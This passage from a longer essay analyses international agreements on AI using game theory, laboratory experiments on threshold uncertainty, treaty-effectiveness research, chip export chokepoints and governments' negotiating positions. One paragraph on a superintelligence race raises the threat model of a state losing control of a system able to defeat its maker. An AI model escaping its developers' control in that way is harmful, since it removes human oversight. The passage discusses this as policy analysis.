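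A state may also reject a beneficial deal because a rival would gain more from it. This concern is strongest in a race that one side could win outright. Over decades, a state that falls behind has time to catch up, but small differences still add up. If one economy grows by 3 per cent a year and another by 2 per cent, the first will grow by about a third relative to the second over thirty years.

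Distrust is a problem in any agreement that states can secretly break. Satellites can photograph the data centres that the largest AI training projects need, but they can't show whether a ministry's officials still make its decisions. Cheating is therefore harder to detect in an agreement on the slow build-up of AI influence and dependence than in one on large training projects, though the other side also has longer to respond.

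Countries that sell AI and countries that buy it want different things from a treaty. This difference would matter less if both feared the same sudden disaster. But a slow build-up of AI-related influence and dependence makes the sellers richer and the buyers more dependent, so they may not even agree that there is a problem.

Domestic lobbying against limits gets stronger with time. A government that faces a sudden threat may act before opponents can organise, but each year of slow build-up adds companies, employees and customers who would lose from a limit. Ministers' short time horizons also do the most harm when the benefits of restraint are decades away. A protected budget or independent agency may help a government keep its own promises, but it can't bind a foreign government.

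Nobody knows how much dependence on AI is too much, and this uncertainty may be the most damaging obstacle to agreement. Researchers have tested a similar kind of uncertainty in the laboratory.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two states each choose whether to build a risky kind of AI or hold back. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

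| | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state builds | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a state that builds alone gets 4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains 1 by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by building. A treaty therefore has to change the payoffs. If inspectors catch 40 per cent of violations, the penalty must exceed 2.5 to outweigh the gain of 1 from building.

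If building alone has a payoff of only 2, the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if p is above one half. The treaty has to convince each state that the other is more likely than not to hold back, but it doesn't need a penalty.

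States usually face each other year after year, which can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can threaten to build for ever once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let δ be the weight a government gives next year relative to this year, and k the number of years it takes to discover cheating. Restraint then pays if

δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If states discover cheating within a year, a government will not cheat even if it values next year only a little over a third as much as this year. If discovery takes ten years, it has to value next year about 90 per cent as much. Slow detection and short time horizons therefore make each other worse, and an agreement about slow build-up is likely to suffer from both.

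### A race to superintelligence

Some Americans want their government to race China to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-developed case that such a race is a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race make, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. But they argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

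If a state tried to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm other great powers, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. The state might also lose control of its own system. Gaining such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control, and a system that could defeat other great powers could also defeat its maker. Even if the state kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overthrow its democracy. Winning the race alone would therefore be worse than both sides staying out of it.

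Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 and the other payoffs are the same as in the trust dilemma above. A state should then hold back if it sees even a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Imperfect inspections can also raise confidence considerably. Suppose a state starts out 40 per cent confident in its rival's restraint, and inspectors would detect a secret project 80 per cent of the time and wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when none exists. After a clean inspection, the state's confidence should rise to 75 per cent.

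Whether 75 per cent is enough depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. In another example from the same paper, the United States needs much more confidence. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident in China's restraint. This example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. If those raised the total risk of building to 30 per cent, 70 per cent confidence would be enough, and one clean inspection would provide it. The confidence a government needs therefore also depends on how dangerous it believes its own project to be.

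The argument does not extend to the slow build-up of influence and dependence. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed". They draw on work by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that verification is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to see so much that they may learn secrets a state needs for its security. Software in tax offices, banks and barracks would not stand out from other uses of AI the way a superintelligence project probably would.

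The payoffs also differ when AI influence builds up slowly. A country that lets AI run its companies while others hold back may enjoy decades of faster growth before any harm appears, so the decision whether to hold back looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping up a few inspectors' skills poses no such dilemma, since a country benefits from its own inspectors whatever its neighbours do. Governments therefore need to assess the incentives for each measure separately.

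### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how uncertainty affects cooperation, run with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents. In the basic version, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. An equal share of that total was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

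| What the students did not know | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, and then bought fewer than half that number. In the basic version, both failures happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

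The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and the other students have bought 135 chips, a student who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and pays the buyer another 5 cents. A chip costs €1, so the buyer loses money on average even though the chip is worth €2 to the group, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

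The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds cover a range of W chips, contributing one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15/W. That reduction must be at least 95 cents, the chip's price minus its 5-cent return, so W can be at most 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 so closely that the two papers probably share data and are not fully independent.

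Real negotiators meet repeatedly and may learn more about the danger as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this using a ten-round game, played in groups of six by 240 people at an Australian university. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups without an exact figure unexpectedly received a narrower range.

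On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–$156 did not help. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement was not statistically significant. An early warning may therefore come too late, or be too imprecise, to restore cooperation.

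The results of these experiments probably apply to shared limits on AI, at least in direction. The uncertainty about AI is far greater than any level at which players in the laboratory managed to cooperate. At the same rates of decline, Sahoo's equation put the point of no return between four and seventeen years away, depending on the threshold. The players knew that a threshold existed, whereas nobody knows whether there is a single one for AI. Climate talks have followed a similar pattern. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments agreed to keep warming below 2°C but pledged too little to do it, though disputes between rich and poor countries also contributed.

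The experiments are much less informative about preserving skills. A student who bought a chip got back 5 cents of each euro, while a country that trains its own inspectors keeps most of the benefit. Governments also have far more than €15 at stake and, unlike the students, can punish one another with tariffs.

Negotiators can choose a limit where science doesn't supply one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The proposed limits are low because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. Every country would know what a negotiated limit requires, but a country that crosses it faces only the penalties that other governments are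 willing to impose.

A limit on computing operations may also become less useful over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that dangerous abilities may come to need less compute, so more countries and companies could break an agreement. The paper calls the level at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point".

### Do treaties work?

If uncertainty removes the natural incentive to cooperate, a treaty has to supply another. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of how often treaties succeed. According to an interview in Nautilus, *Do international treaties work?*, they searched some 24,000 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and were able to combine the results of 82.

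Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* finds that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Among treaty design choices, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help in those areas, while rules on complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Agreements negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, and effects were larger when countries signed than when the treaty later came into legal force.

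This is discouraging for anyone who hopes transparency will be enough. In a trust dilemma, states should hold back when they can see that others are doing the same. Most treaties may deal with something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, or their transparency rules may be too weak to show who is cheating.

There are good reasons to doubt such a general verdict. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) studied three agreements on cross-border air pollution. It compared each country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of other countries whose emissions had followed a similar path before the agreement. All three agreements cut emissions by much more than this comparison predicted. The Montreal Protocol also clearly worked, so an average over many environmental treaties is a poor guide to what a well-designed treaty could do.

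Countries also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to measure a treaty's effects. A government that already plans to cut pollution may sign a treaty to do so, making the treaty look more effective than it is. A repressive government may sign a human rights treaty to improve its reputation, making the treaty look useless or harmful. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries that were already willing to comply and still constrain them afterwards.

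*Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) links better-performing environmental organisations to cleaner air in their member countries. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the link may not be causal, because states choose which agreements to join and tend to set goals they can achieve. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey.

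Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have seemed ineffective because researchers had not studied them well enough. Even so, their review is a good reason to ask of any proposed AI treaty what would happen to a country that broke it.

### Chokepoints as leverage

States that control a chokepoint can use it to pressure others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. They argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. For example, the United States used records from the payments network SWIFT to trace terrorists' money, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

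AI chips are now a leading example, because so few companies work at each stage of production that pressure on them could affect a whole country's supply. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, including those made by Taiwan's TSMC. The United States had already persuaded the Dutch government to withhold a licence for ASML's most advanced machines.

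Governments can also trade this leverage for something else. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China without a licence, but reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended the controls for a year.

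A state with this kind of leverage has a reason to resist agreements that would limit it. If a treaty guaranteed every member access to chips, the United States could no longer threaten to withhold them. Using the leverage also tends to weaken it, because customers who have been cut off once will look for other suppliers or make their own chips. A leading state may therefore want to keep its freedom to act while its advantage lasts, and by the time it prefers an agreement, it may have less to offer.

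Dependent states also have reasons to resist an agreement. A limit on building large AI systems would do relatively little harm to the countries that already have them, but might leave all others permanently dependent on them for AI. India refused to join the 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons for a similar reason, because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons but required all others to go without. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. A country that buys its AI from one of them might also hesitate to support an agreement that its supplier opposes. When Anthropic suspended two models to comply with export controls in 2026, foreign customers saw how quickly access could end.

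The same chokepoints could make a treaty easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose using the chip industry's concentration to track new chips, and banning groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Governments that gave up some of their power to pressure rivals could then check whether those rivals were keeping their promises.

### What governments want

**The United States** is willing to discuss AI internationally but opposes giving international bodies authority over it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration that China, France, India and dozens of others supported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control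 of AI by international bodies. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate considered the panel an overreach of the UN's role.

That same month the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration. Its behaviour is consistent with its position as the leading supplier. It has the most to lose from rules made by a majority of countries, and it can use export controls and sales of American AI to get much of what it wants without a treaty.

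**China** supports a larger role for the UN and voted for the panel. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China gains from this position because it wants fewer export controls and more support from developing countries, many of which are potential customers for its open-weight models. But supporting the UN does not commit China to accepting limits, and it has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

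**The European Union** has a detailed law on AI and wants other countries to adopt similar rules, partly so that its companies are not disadvantaged. It signed the Paris declaration, and European governments broadly supported the UN panel. But Europe also depends on American cloud companies and fears falling further behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Britain, no longer a member, joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris, citing national security and a lack of practical detail on global governance.

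**Developing countries** mostly want access to AI and a say in how others govern it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks over the UN panel in a Council on Foreign Relations article. The bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more influence over the choice of experts. Richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating principles. In August 2025 they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open.

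This dispute was only about a body that reviews research. It would be much harder to negotiate who may build or sell what, and a group of 134 countries might not stay united. Some have oil money and are building large data centres, while others lack reliable electricity.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since neither wanted software to start a nuclear war. The agreement included no way to check compliance and did not lead to a broader understanding on AI. By the summer of 2026, Brookings saw the divide between the two countries widening.

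### Making agreement easier

Small groups of countries may succeed where the UN can't. In the earlier example, ten countries could each pay 1 to bring every country a benefit of 0.3. If four agree to pay, each gets back 1.2. If one of them left, the other three would get only 0.9 each and would stop paying, so all four have a reason to stay. But a fifth country already gets the 1.2 without paying, and joining would cost it 1 and bring it only another 0.3.

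The club will grow only if members get a further benefit that outsiders do not, and that benefit is worth more than 0.7. Under the Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI club could offer its members a secure supply of chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such offers would turn a chokepoint into a reason to join, though countries might reasonably see them as a threat.

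For the most powerful AI, a club of countries would achieve little unless it included both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two could encourage other countries. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) note in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that many people saw a joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions as this kind of encouragement. A club of middle-sized countries could do more about the slow build-up of dependence on AI, for example by simultaneously banning AI systems from owning assets in any of their markets.

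Side payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose from an agreement. If an agreement is worth 10 to one country and costs another 2, the first can pay the second 3 and both come out ahead. Chemnick (2022) notes in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* that the protocol's fund did this for poorer countries that might otherwise have missed its targets. Rich countries could similarly offer computing capacity to countries that accept limits on AI, but this might make the recipients more dependent on their suppliers. Paying to train accountants, doctors and engineers who can also work without AI would avoid that problem, although governments eager for growth might prefer the computing capacity.

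Governments could also agree on measurement before limits, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The data might reduce the uncertainty about the threshold that ruined cooperation in laboratory experiments. Those experiments suggest that the uncertainty would have to shrink to within a few per cent of the threshold on either side, and no research on dependence on AI is close to that precise. If states are in a trust dilemma, even rough measurements could give them enough confidence to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma better data would identify cheaters without stopping them.

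Even if the negotiations failed, each country could still act on its own results, as Germany did after PISA.
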